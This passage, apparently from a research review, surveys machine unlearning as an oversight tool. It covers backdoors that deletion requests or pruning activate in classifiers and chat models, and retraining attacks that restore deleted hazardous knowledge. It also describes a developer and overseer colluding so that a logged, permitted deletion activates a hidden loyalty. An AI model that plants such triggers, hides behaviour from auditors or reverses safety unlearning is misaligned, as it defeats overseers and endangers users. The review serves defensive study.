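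The attack by Liu and colleagues (2024) comes closest to creating a backdoor by deletion alone. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) reports that it can turn a clean classifier into a backdoored one without tampered training data, if the attacker can query the model to design the trigger and choose what to delete. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) gives a similar account, in which the attacker contributes ordinary training data and later asks for some of it to be deleted. However, *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups the attack with those that rely on false labels. The accounts may differ because the attack also has a version that uses tampered data. When Arazzi and colleagues reproduced that version on CIFAR-10, deletion raised its success rate from 23% to between 45% and 65%, depending on the type of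 network.

Stronger results come from attackers who prepared the training data. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, had the attacker contribute some images that teach the backdoor and others, with correct labels, that counteract it. The finished classifier behaved almost normally until the attacker asked the company to delete the correct images. Zhao and colleagues achieved the same effect with correct labels on all the attacker's images, which makes the tampering harder to spot. Arazzi and colleagues had the system unlearn only images that nobody had altered, so an inspector who examined the requests would have found nothing wrong with them. All three studies used image classifiers, and all three included CIFAR-10:

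| Study | Training images the attacker supplied or altered | Success before deletion | Success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.8% | 0.5% | 78% |
| Arazzi and colleagues | about 5% | 28% | 78–93% |
| Zhao and colleagues | about 4% | 9–14% | 87–89% |

Zhang and colleagues' result poses the most serious challenge to the idea that deletion is safe, because they used the strictest form of removal. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data after each batch of deletion requests, so a better unlearning method would not have helped. The remaining data still contained the images that create the backdoor.

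Averaged over the four image datasets, the first half of the deletions raised the attack's success rate by only about 10 percentage points, and the second half raised it by about 72. An overseer who checked the model after each small batch would have seen little cause for alarm until late in the process. This is a reason to limit the total number of deletions as well as the size of each one.

Arazzi and colleagues' attack is less alarming than its success rate suggests. The attack was already visible before any deletion, when the model mislabelled more than a quarter of triggered images, and their classifier was weak, labelling only about 71% of the retained CIFAR-10 images correctly. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that could delete only images that had actually been in the training data. Its success rate after deletion ranged from 39% to 77%, depending on the unlearning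 method.

Zhao and colleagues' own attack needed 250 deletions, or half a percent of the CIFAR-10 training images. With two of the three unlearning methods they tried, the classifier's accuracy on normal images also dropped, from about 93% to between 81% and 83%. Deleting the same number of innocent images caused a comparable drop, so an overseer who noticed the drop might not be able to tell that it came from an attack. They then tried to remove the released backdoor with another deletion, pruning neurons that are mostly inactive on normal images. This worked only after they had pruned so many neurons that accuracy on normal images fell substantially.

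Attackers don't necessarily need access to the model. Alam and colleagues built a concealed backdoor that required the attacker only to contribute training images and later request the deletion of some of them. Concealment cut one backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 17.7%, and deletion restored it to a high level. An attacker could meet these requirements fairly easily at a company that collects training data from the public.

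Zhang and colleagues tested some partial defences. In one, they split the training data among several smaller models that vote on the answer, so each model sees only a fraction of the attacker's images. With nine models, the attacker needed 2,500 images on CIFAR-10 instead of 400, but accuracy on normal images fell from 87% to 78%. They also devised two ways to detect malicious deletion requests from the model's outputs, which worked well in their tests but less well once they split the data.

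### Language models that turn harmful when pruned

In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a related attack on language models. People often prune downloaded models to run them on cheaper hardware, and vLLM, a popular program for running language models, supports three standard pruning methods. Egashira and colleagues prepared five open chat models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, that seemed normal until someone pruned them. They trained harmful behaviour into weights that pruning usually keeps and a correction into weights that it usually deletes. The two cancelled out until pruning removed the correction.

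The attack had three versions. After pruning, models given the first version complied with harmful requests in up to 95.7% of tests, those given the second refused harmless requests in up to 98.7%, and those given the third worked a chosen word into their answers in up to 99.5%. Success exceeded 90% with each of the three pruning methods, although the attacker didn't know in advance which one the user would pick. Before pruning, the models performed about as well as the originals on standard tests of ability and safety.

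This attacker needed far more access than someone who sends in deletion requests. Only a person who controls the weights before release can prepare a model this way, such as its developer or someone who uploads an altered copy to a public site. But the user who triggers the behaviour by pruning the model can be innocent. Pruning methods choose weights by a formula, so the user's choices add almost no information, and the harmful content comes entirely from the earlier training.

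Under a deletion-only rule, then, limits on the overseer's choice don't protect against a dishonest developer. The two could also work together. The developer could prepare a model so that one routine deletion activates a hidden loyalty, and the overseer could then make that deletion openly. The log would contain only a permitted change, and an auditor who checked that the overseer had only set weights to zero would find nothing wrong.

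Carefully chosen deletions can also do harm in language models that nobody has prepared in advance. Wei and colleagues (2024), cited by Egashira and colleagues, undermined models' safety training by removing selected weights. This took away a restraint on harmful abilities the models already had, as did Arditi and colleagues' removal of the refusal direction.

Egashira and colleagues also cite attacks in which fine-tuning or storing the weights at lower precision triggers the planted behaviour. None of this makes deletion worse than addition, because an overseer who could only add would run the same risk of triggering behaviour that a developer had hidden. Safety tests run before either kind of change are weak evidence about the model after it.

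## Retraining tests: whether deleted knowledge stays deleted

A deletion that creates nothing harmful can still fail, because the deleted knowledge may come back. Most of the unlearning methods tested leave much of the knowledge in the weights and mainly stop the model from expressing it. Brief retraining then restores it, sometimes on text unrelated to the subject. Facts that a model learned late, by fine-tuning, may be easier to remove permanently. Some methods from 2025 and 2026 resist retraining much better, but so far only against a narrow range of attacks.

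### How the test works

If an unlearned model does no better than guessing on hazardous questions, it may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it and not use it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test to tell these apart. Their standard for removal is strict: if the right answer to a question had been different, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Suppose a model has to unlearn whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If anyone could work out from the new weights which year the original model had learned, the information is still there. With Y for the right answer, θ for the original weights and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, removal requires

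I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They start from facts that are independent of one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980. They split the facts into five groups of 157, make the model unlearn all five, fine-tune it on four, and then quiz it on the fifth. The four groups contain no clues to the fifth, so a large rise in the score must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. The result is a recovery rate:

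recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

Suppose the original model scores 60% on the fifth group, with or without the extra training. Unlearning cuts this to 30%, and retraining on the other four groups raises it to 53%. The recovery rate is 53/60, or about 88%. This ratio makes recovery look somewhat more complete than it is, because a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing on these four-option questions, which would count as a recovery rate of 42%. Measured from 25%, the model has regained 28 of its original 35 points, or 80%.

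Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open model, with three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The sets were twentieth-century events and their dates, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP. They cut WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785 because many drew on the same information. They had the model unlearn the facts as ordinary sentences but tested it with multiple-choice questions, so it could not pass by forgetting the facts in only one format.

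Deeb and Roger tried gradient ascent with a retain term, representation misdirection, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% on all three sets of facts. When they strengthened representation misdirection until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates, so the need to protect other knowledge was not what made unlearning fail.

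### Random birthdays and a corrected result

A fourth set, which paired invented names with random birth years, gave a different result. These facts could not have been in the pretraining data, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning. The first version of their paper reported that these facts also came back. Then a reviewer for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, asked about duplicate names, and they found that a few names appeared more than once with different birth years. After they replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, but still high for representation misdirection.

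A recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so little recoverable knowledge can have remained. Unlearning can therefore work, at least on facts a model learned late.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. Two results count against a rival explanation, which is that retraining on some birthdays might not revive the others, even if they were still there, because the birthdays were random and a model has to memorise each one in isolation. First, the dates of historical events are also nearly independent of one another, and retraining recovered them almost completely. Second, retraining can evidently revive isolated facts that are still present, as Deeb and Roger found when they checked the test itself. They taught a model birthdays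 by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge must have remained in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

Mixing invented birthdays into pretraining would better separate the two explanations. So far, the exception has been seen with only one set of facts. Still, it casts doubt on tests that teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning and then have it unlearn them, such as TOFU, a widely used benchmark about fictitious authors. These tests may make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

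The exception is somewhat encouraging for a deletion-only rule. If late additions are easier to remove, overseers may have a fair chance of deleting something a developer planted by fine-tuning. But Deeb and Roger had a complete list of the birthdays, whereas overseers who suspect a secret loyalty may not know whom it serves or what triggers it.

### Teaching false facts

One of Deeb and Roger's three methods was to train the model on a sentence for every wrong answer to each question. The idea is that if a model has learned several dates for the same event, it may no longer be able to tell which is true. On facts from pretraining, this lowered accuracy less than the other two methods did, and retraining undid the drop.

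One weakness is that the choice of falsehoods depends on the truth. A model trained on 1947, 1949 and 1950 as founding dates for the World Health Organization has seen every option except the correct one, 1948, so its weights still contain information about the answer. Replacing each fact with its opposite would be no better, because an attacker who noticed the pattern could reverse it. The false sentences may also have been too little training material, compared with the thousands of documents that Slocum and colleagues used to instil false claims. In any case, a strict deletion-only rule would forbid this method.

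### Harmless text that revives deleted material

The attacker in Deeb and Roger's test has some of the deleted facts, but attackers often don't need any. In benign relearning, unlearned material returns after fine-tuning on harmless text that doesn't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. They then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters, with details such as Harry's date of birth, and the model reproduced the passage.

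A shared topic may explain little of why the descriptions revived the passage. In a benchmark called BLUR, which sorted retraining texts into three levels of relevance, the more relevant texts revived more deleted knowledge. But Yoon and colleagues found that the sets of texts differed in size, so some models trained for more steps than others. They also found that BLUR measured recovery only at the end of one pass through the texts, although recovery rises and falls along the way. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score at any step, most of the difference disappeared. On Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text revived about as much as descriptions of Harry did.

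They then tested whether sentence structure matters more. Using TOFU, they had a model unlearn ten fictitious authors and checked whether it could still give an author's full name when told the place and date of birth. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. To measure the resemblance between two sentences, they counted the single-character changes d needed to turn one into the other:

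similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence)

The set about other authors was more similar to the test questions than the set about the same authors (an average of 0.45 versus 0.23), and it restored more of the deleted names with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, a few steps of retraining on the set about other authors restored the names, while many steps on the set about the same authors restored none.

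This is good evidence against topic as the main cause, but less conclusive about structure. The two sets of questions differ in content as well as phrasing, so the similar sentences may only have restored the model's tendency to give full names. The model also learned TOFU's facts through fine-tuning. Still, on either reading, a company can't protect an unlearned model just by screening training data for dangerous subjects. The finding may also help explain why Deeb and Roger recovered so much, because their retraining and test questions shared a multiple-choice format.

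As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues paraphrase the forget set into many different sentence structures before unlearning. In their experiments, this suppressed benign relearning and made the original unlearning faster.

### Fast learning or retained knowledge

Retraining a model on the same material it unlearned may show only that models learn quickly. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, includes a test of this kind. One pass of fine-tuning on the forget set weakened the unlearning achieved by both BLADE and a rival method, but the test cannot separate what the models had retained from what they learned afresh. This attack is also less worrying, since anyone who can carry it out already has the forbidden material.

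Better tests keep the answers out of the retraining data and include a model that never had the knowledge. The 31.2% score on the birthdays comes from such a comparison. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) ran a clearer one in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers that had unlearned particular training images. Accuracy on those images was about 50% after unlearning, but rose to nearly 100% when they fine-tuned the classifiers only on the remaining training images. A classifier trained from scratch without the unlearned images stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning. Fast learning can't explain this difference, because both kinds of classifier were fine-tuned on the same images.

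A subtler version of the objection is that unlearning might remove the facts but leave the weights in a state from which a little related training can restore them. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the information would still be in the weights, because that state would depend on the facts. An attacker could recover the facts either way.

Passing a retraining test does not prove that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that reviving some facts would leave the others hidden. A method might also make a model hard to fine-tune without removing anything. When they tried a wide range of learning rates on RepNoise, a defence designed to obstruct harmful fine-tuning, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the undefended model. Another defence, TAR, fails when the attacker trains only a small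 number of parameters.

The test also applies only to facts. An ability such as programming doesn't divide into independent parts, so training a model on part of the ability would also teach it the rest.

### A shared switch

Unlearning seems to be shallow in much the same way as refusal training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* summarises a study that found the two about equally easy to undo, because both mostly obscure knowledge. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) also report that knowledge can persist after unlearning. They studied two-layer networks simple enough that a researcher can read the stored knowledge directly from the weights, though language models are far more complex.

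In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that unlearning adds an inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set (the data the model is meant to forget). Retraining on any part of that set would disable the inhibitor and restore all the suppressed knowledge. If so, several separate inhibitors should be harder to disable than one.

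The method creates separate inhibitors by unlearning in stages. With the forget set divided into groups A, B and C, the model first unlearns A while training preserves B and C. It then unlearns A and B while preserving C, and finally unlearns all three. The first stage has to suppress A without affecting B or C, so A should get its own inhibitor. Retraining on C should then leave that inhibitor in place.

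Qian and colleagues tried this on WMDP with representation misdirection. They retrained the model on one group, using either multiple-choice questions or raw text on the same subject, and tested it on another:

| Retrained on | Tested on | Retraining material | Accuracy after ordinary unlearning | Accuracy after layered unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | Questions | 43% | 26% |
| C | A | Raw text | 50% | 36% |
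| A | C | Questions | 45% | 50% |
| A | C | Raw text | 49% | 54% |

The 26% in the first row is close to guessing, which fits the theory well. But the protection works in only one direction, because an attacker who has material from group A can recover C more easily than after ordinary unlearning. Raw text also bypasses part of the defence. With a different unlearning method, layering gave weaker protection, but in both directions. It cut accuracy on A after retraining on C from 52% to 42%, and accuracy on C after retraining on A from 50% to 41%.

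A developer could put the most dangerous material in the first group, but an attacker would then want examples of that material. The method also becomes harder to use with more groups because the model must learn to distinguish every pair, and the number of pairs rises from three with three groups to 45 with ten.

### Changes in the directions that are easiest to restore

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a geometric explanation for why retraining can restore deleted knowledge. When a model processes the texts it is meant to forget (the forget set), its activations vary a great deal along a few directions, called the dominant components, and only slightly along many others, called the minor components. The dominant components tend to reflect what the texts have in common, such as topic and grammar, while the minor ones reflect details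 of individual texts. They found that unlearning mostly changes activations along the dominant components, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change.

They also derived an approximate formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses along a component:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that component, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. Suppose cT = 0.03. For a dominant component with a variance of 100, the share is 1 − exp(−3), or about 95%. For a minor component with a variance of 1, it is 1 − exp(−0.03), or about 3%. The minor component would need a hundred times as many steps to reach 95%. Xiao and colleagues argue that even that many steps would probably fail, because different examples push a minor component in different directions and their effects cancel out. The derivation treats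 the model's response to small weight changes as linear, so it indicates the likely pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

Their remedy subtracts the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget term, so that the unlearning acts on the minor ones. They combined it with an earlier method by Sondej and Yang that filters dominant components out of the weight updates. The table gives accuracy on a reduced set of WMDP's cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scored 57.6%. "MLP Breaking" is an unlearning method that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions.

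| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Representation misdirection | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Representation misdirection, minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking, filtered updates | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking, filtered updates and minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The last row shows a large improvement. On the biology questions, the model treated with the same combination scored 26.4% after retraining, close to guessing, while the original model scored 64.0%. On the dates of historical events, the scores were 30.9% and 68.4%. These are all facts from pretraining, on which the methods Deeb and Roger tested had failed.

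Most of the improvement comes from the filtered updates. Targeting minor components does little without them, but it does add something. When Xiao and colleagues subtracted 32 random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after retraining was 37.6% instead of 31.6%. They caution that they focused on retraining and did not test whether cleverly worded prompts, or storing the weights at lower precision, would bring the knowledge back. RepNoise also looked strong until Deeb and Roger tried more learning rates, so this result still needs testing by people who are trying to break it.

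### Distance and sharpness

Other explanations are based on the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found that two properties predict how well an unlearned image classifier resists retraining: the straight-line distance between its weights and the original ones, and whether models stay accurate all the way along the line between them. If the weights are close to the original and accuracy doesn't drop along that line, a little training can easily restore the deleted knowledge. They used this finding to design methods that push the weights further away, and report better resistance than with earlier methods.

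*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a related account by Fan and colleagues. Unlearning by negative preference optimization, a milder relative of gradient ascent, leaves a model at a sharp minimum. The forget term is low at exactly those weights but rises steeply around them, so a small change undoes the unlearning. Fan and colleagues therefore train against the worst small change δ:

minimise over θ: max L_forget(θ + δ), for all δ of length at most ρ

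together with the usual retain term. This looks for weights where the unlearning survives any nudge up to size ρ. Xiao and colleagues tried the approach and found its benefits inconsistent, often at some cost to the model's usefulness. An attacker also doesn't have to stop at ρ.

*Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the existing loss functions but changes how training turns them into weight updates. Standard training adjusts each weight more or less separately, whereas this method treats each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix G of desired changes can be written as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V give a set of directions and Σ gives how strongly G acts along each. The method drops Σ and updates the weights by −ηUVᵀ, where η is the step size. If G acts with strength 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, the update acts equally along both. This gives weak directions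 a larger share of the change, which may help for the reason Xiao and colleagues give.

Choi and colleagues had a model unlearn a tenth of the TOFU benchmark, then retrained it on a tenth of the deleted material. They measured the shortest prefix of a deleted answer from which the model could produce the rest. With all three loss functions tested, deleted knowledge was harder to recover after matrix-structured updates than after standard ones. Negative preference optimization with matrix-structured updates produced a model close to one that had never learned the material. However, TOFU's facts come from fine-tuning, and they may be easier to delete than facts learned in pretraining.

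### Deleting again after each fine-tuning

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, accept that retraining will undo unlearning, so they make unlearning easy to repeat. Their K-FADE method and two earlier methods each cut a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64% to about 30%. They then fine-tuned the models for 200 steps of eight examples each, and nearly all the lost accuracy came back. Ordinary Wikipedia articles were enough to restore the models unlearned with the two earlier methods. K-FADE held up better against Wikipedia, but not against harmless papers on virology and biology.

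A company that controls the weights can store the change that unlearning made and add it again after any fine-tuning:

new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

This restored part of the deletion even in models that McKinney and colleagues had retrained directly on hazardous text. It worked better with K-FADE than with the earlier methods. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can use it, but it cannot protect a model that people have downloaded.

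Overseers could use the same arrangement by requiring a developer to add the stored change after every update and having an auditor check that the developer had done so. The auditor would also have to test each new model, because a stored change restores only part of the deletion and may have different effects after a major update. Other approaches use data filtering or distillation to prepare for removal before or during training.

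### Who can bring knowledge back

Anyone with a model's weights can try these attacks. Xiao and colleagues note that any later user of an open model can reverse typical unlearning with minimal fine-tuning. Customers of a fine-tuning service can do the same without seeing the weights, unless the company repeats the deletion afterward. People who can only chat with a model can't retrain it, but they may be able to recover deleted knowledge through prompts alone. Deeb and Roger cite work in which hand-written prompts extracted hazardous information from a model after unlearning by representation misdirection.

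Developers can also restore deleted knowledge by accident. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on unrelated tasks sometimes does this, so a company that deletes hazardous knowledge from a model and then fine-tunes it for customer service may need to test for that knowledge again.

More durable unlearning would help dishonest overseers as well as honest ones. Xiao and colleagues warn that people could use it to hide where a model came from. With present methods, someone who has the weights can probably restore much of what a censor deleted. Deletions that better resist retraining will be harder to reverse, including those the overseer should never have made.

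## Training experiments: removal prepared before or during training

Retraining can undo most deletions made after training because the information remains in the weights. A developer can instead keep the material out of the training data, rebuild the model after unlearning, or confine the material to a part of the model that can easily be removed later. These methods usually last longer than ordinary unlearning, but they require control over training, which overseers under a deletion-only rule wouldn't have.

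### Same behaviour, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned something has really lost that knowledge. They trained a small language model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean text. They trained another model of the same design, the oracle, on only the English text. They then trained two student models to copy the oracle's predictions on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

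This training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities q for the next word are from the oracle's probabilities p:

D = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

The sum runs over every possible next word y, and D is zero only if the two models give each word the same probability. Both students brought D close to zero, so their outputs were almost identical to those of a model that had never seen Korean.

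Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual weights relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. They got the same result in a second experiment, with addition and subtraction as the wanted skill and multiplication and division as the unwanted one.

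Many settings of the weights can produce the same outputs. A student that starts from the bilingual weights probably settles on a nearby setting that imitates the oracle but keeps most of the mechanisms for Korean. The retraining tests on unlearned models also suggested that abilities survive removal, but a critic could blame those results on poor unlearning methods. Here the student kept the ability even though it had an ideal model to copy. The result also limits what an auditor can learn by questioning a model, because two models can give the same answers when only one of them could relearn a deleted skill in a few training steps.

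### Unlearning, damaging and rebuilding

Developers don't normally have an oracle, since making one means training a new model on clean data. Lee and colleagues therefore applied three standard unlearning methods and used each resulting model as a teacher, distilling it into a randomly initialized student. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers did, in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. They gained less resistance when the teacher was worse. In arithmetic, representation misdirection produced a teacher that got only 62% of the wanted problems right and still solved 6.8% of the unwanted ones, and its student gained less resistance than the other students.

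Distilling into random weights means training a whole model again. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO, only partly damages the unlearned model, and then repairs it by distillation from an undamaged copy. The damage follows a simple formula:

damaged weights = (1 − α)(unlearned weights) + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the overall damage. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 with a noise value of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. Most of that change comes from shrinking the weight. Lee and colleagues found that shrinking without noise can also work.

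More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took more distillation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and needed 60–80% of the computing. It also required labels for just 0.01% of the training data, whereas perfect filtering requires checking all of it.

These figures come from small models that Lee and colleagues built for the experiment. On Gemma 2 2B, an existing open model, UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods showed a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and MMLU score. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

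Lee has since argued that removal may always take a lot of compute if it is to withstand a determined attacker. Lee's view is that a network stores an ability in weights that also serve other purposes, so removing it means reorganising much of the network, and this takes more compute the more structure has to change. The experiments support this for the methods tested, but they can't rule out a better method. Xiao and colleagues' unlearning method may be an exception, because it resisted retraining without any such reorganisation.

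### Training on filtered data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering on language models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their filter searched every document for terms typical of research on dangerous biology. EleutherAI, a research group behind the project, lists about 6,000 terms in its shorter account, also titled *Deep Ignorance*. The strict version of the filter discarded any document with at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training and 9% from the final stage. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the strict version would have discarded. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

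The filtered models scored close to chance on hazardous biology and about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the standard WMDP biology test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested their models without the options.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. The filtered models improved, but EleutherAI reports that they remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. A small amount of the same fine-tuning defeated the circuit breakers. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also defeated them, though it taught the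 filtered models nothing hazardous.

A filtered model can still use hazardous material supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model blocked this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore still help with the removed subject, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could find the text without the model.

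O'Brien and colleagues also had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong information, and added the rewritten papers to the final stage of training. This protected the models no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

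Filtering seems to work better for facts than for dispositions. Two other groups had filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and found that their models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models that had seen such text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a precise fact comes from a small number of documents, while toxicity or willingness to help with a harmful request doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering works better for a censor who wants a model to know nothing about a massacre than for an honest overseer who wants to remove a model's tendency to flatter the powerful.

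### How much retraining filtering withstands

Filtering becomes more effective with scale, at least by one measure. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and removed medicine from their data, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They compared discarding whole documents with discarding only the medical tokens inside them. To measure the effect, they calculated a slowdown:

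slowdown = (computing used to train the filtered model) / (computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well)

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. But filtering had a smaller advantage when Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical text. Restoring the largest model's ability took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after representation misdirection, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

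Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the documents they had filtered out. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size:

| Method | Model with 113 million weights | Model with 1.03 billion weights |
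|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then representation misdirection | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the larger model, suppression was about 20 times as hard to undo as filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's original training text, and Glarou and Jaggi's attacks overcame every method.

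These numbers are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the two studies measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of particular facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles. A model can get better at that by picking up the articles' vocabulary and style, which may take little text. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the learning rate and schedule that restored each model with the fewest tokens.

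The price of an attack may be easier to compare. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data. Getting the data could cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP tests and texts cost over $200,000 to make, and that a truly dangerous collection might be harder to put together. EleutherAI doesn't expect filtering to hold against attackers with unlimited good data, but hopes it will be enough against those who have little.

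Filtering offers much less protection when the missing data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, with a greater effect in larger models, but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost about $80 or less, even for the largest model.

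### Compartments built for deletion

Filtering always lets some unwanted text through, and a developer who wants several versions of a model, each with different knowledge, must train each one separately. Training a model in compartments can reduce both problems.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their method selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserve a few components in every layer for the unwanted subject. At each training step, the gradient says how to change every weight to improve the model's predictions. The method blocks some of these changes, depending on how the text is labelled:

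| Text | Components the model uses | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved ones only |
| Labelled as wanted | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer deletes the compartment by setting the reserved weights to zero.

The method works well even when some labels are missing. Once the compartment has learned a subject from labelled examples, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the compartment too. Shilov and colleagues measured how much leaks into the rest of the model, using a model with 64 million weights trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted skill. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled. After the compartment was removed, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000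 tokens of it, so the leak was about 0.7%, compared with 100% for a filter that missed the same text.

Shilov and colleagues also trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. After they deleted the compartment, restoring the knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, as many as after filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects and seven times as many as after representation misdirection. But the model needed about 5–6% more computing to reach the same general ability. These models are very small by current standards, and the researchers judged them by how well they predicted text, not by tests of dangerous abilities. They also expect that such models, like filtered ones, could use hazardous text in a prompt.

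Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules alongside a large core module in each layer. For an input h, the combined output of these modules is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

where E₁ is the core, which is always on, and each m is a switch set to 1 or 0 for one subject's module. During training, text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time. In the main experiment, it did so with a probability of one half.

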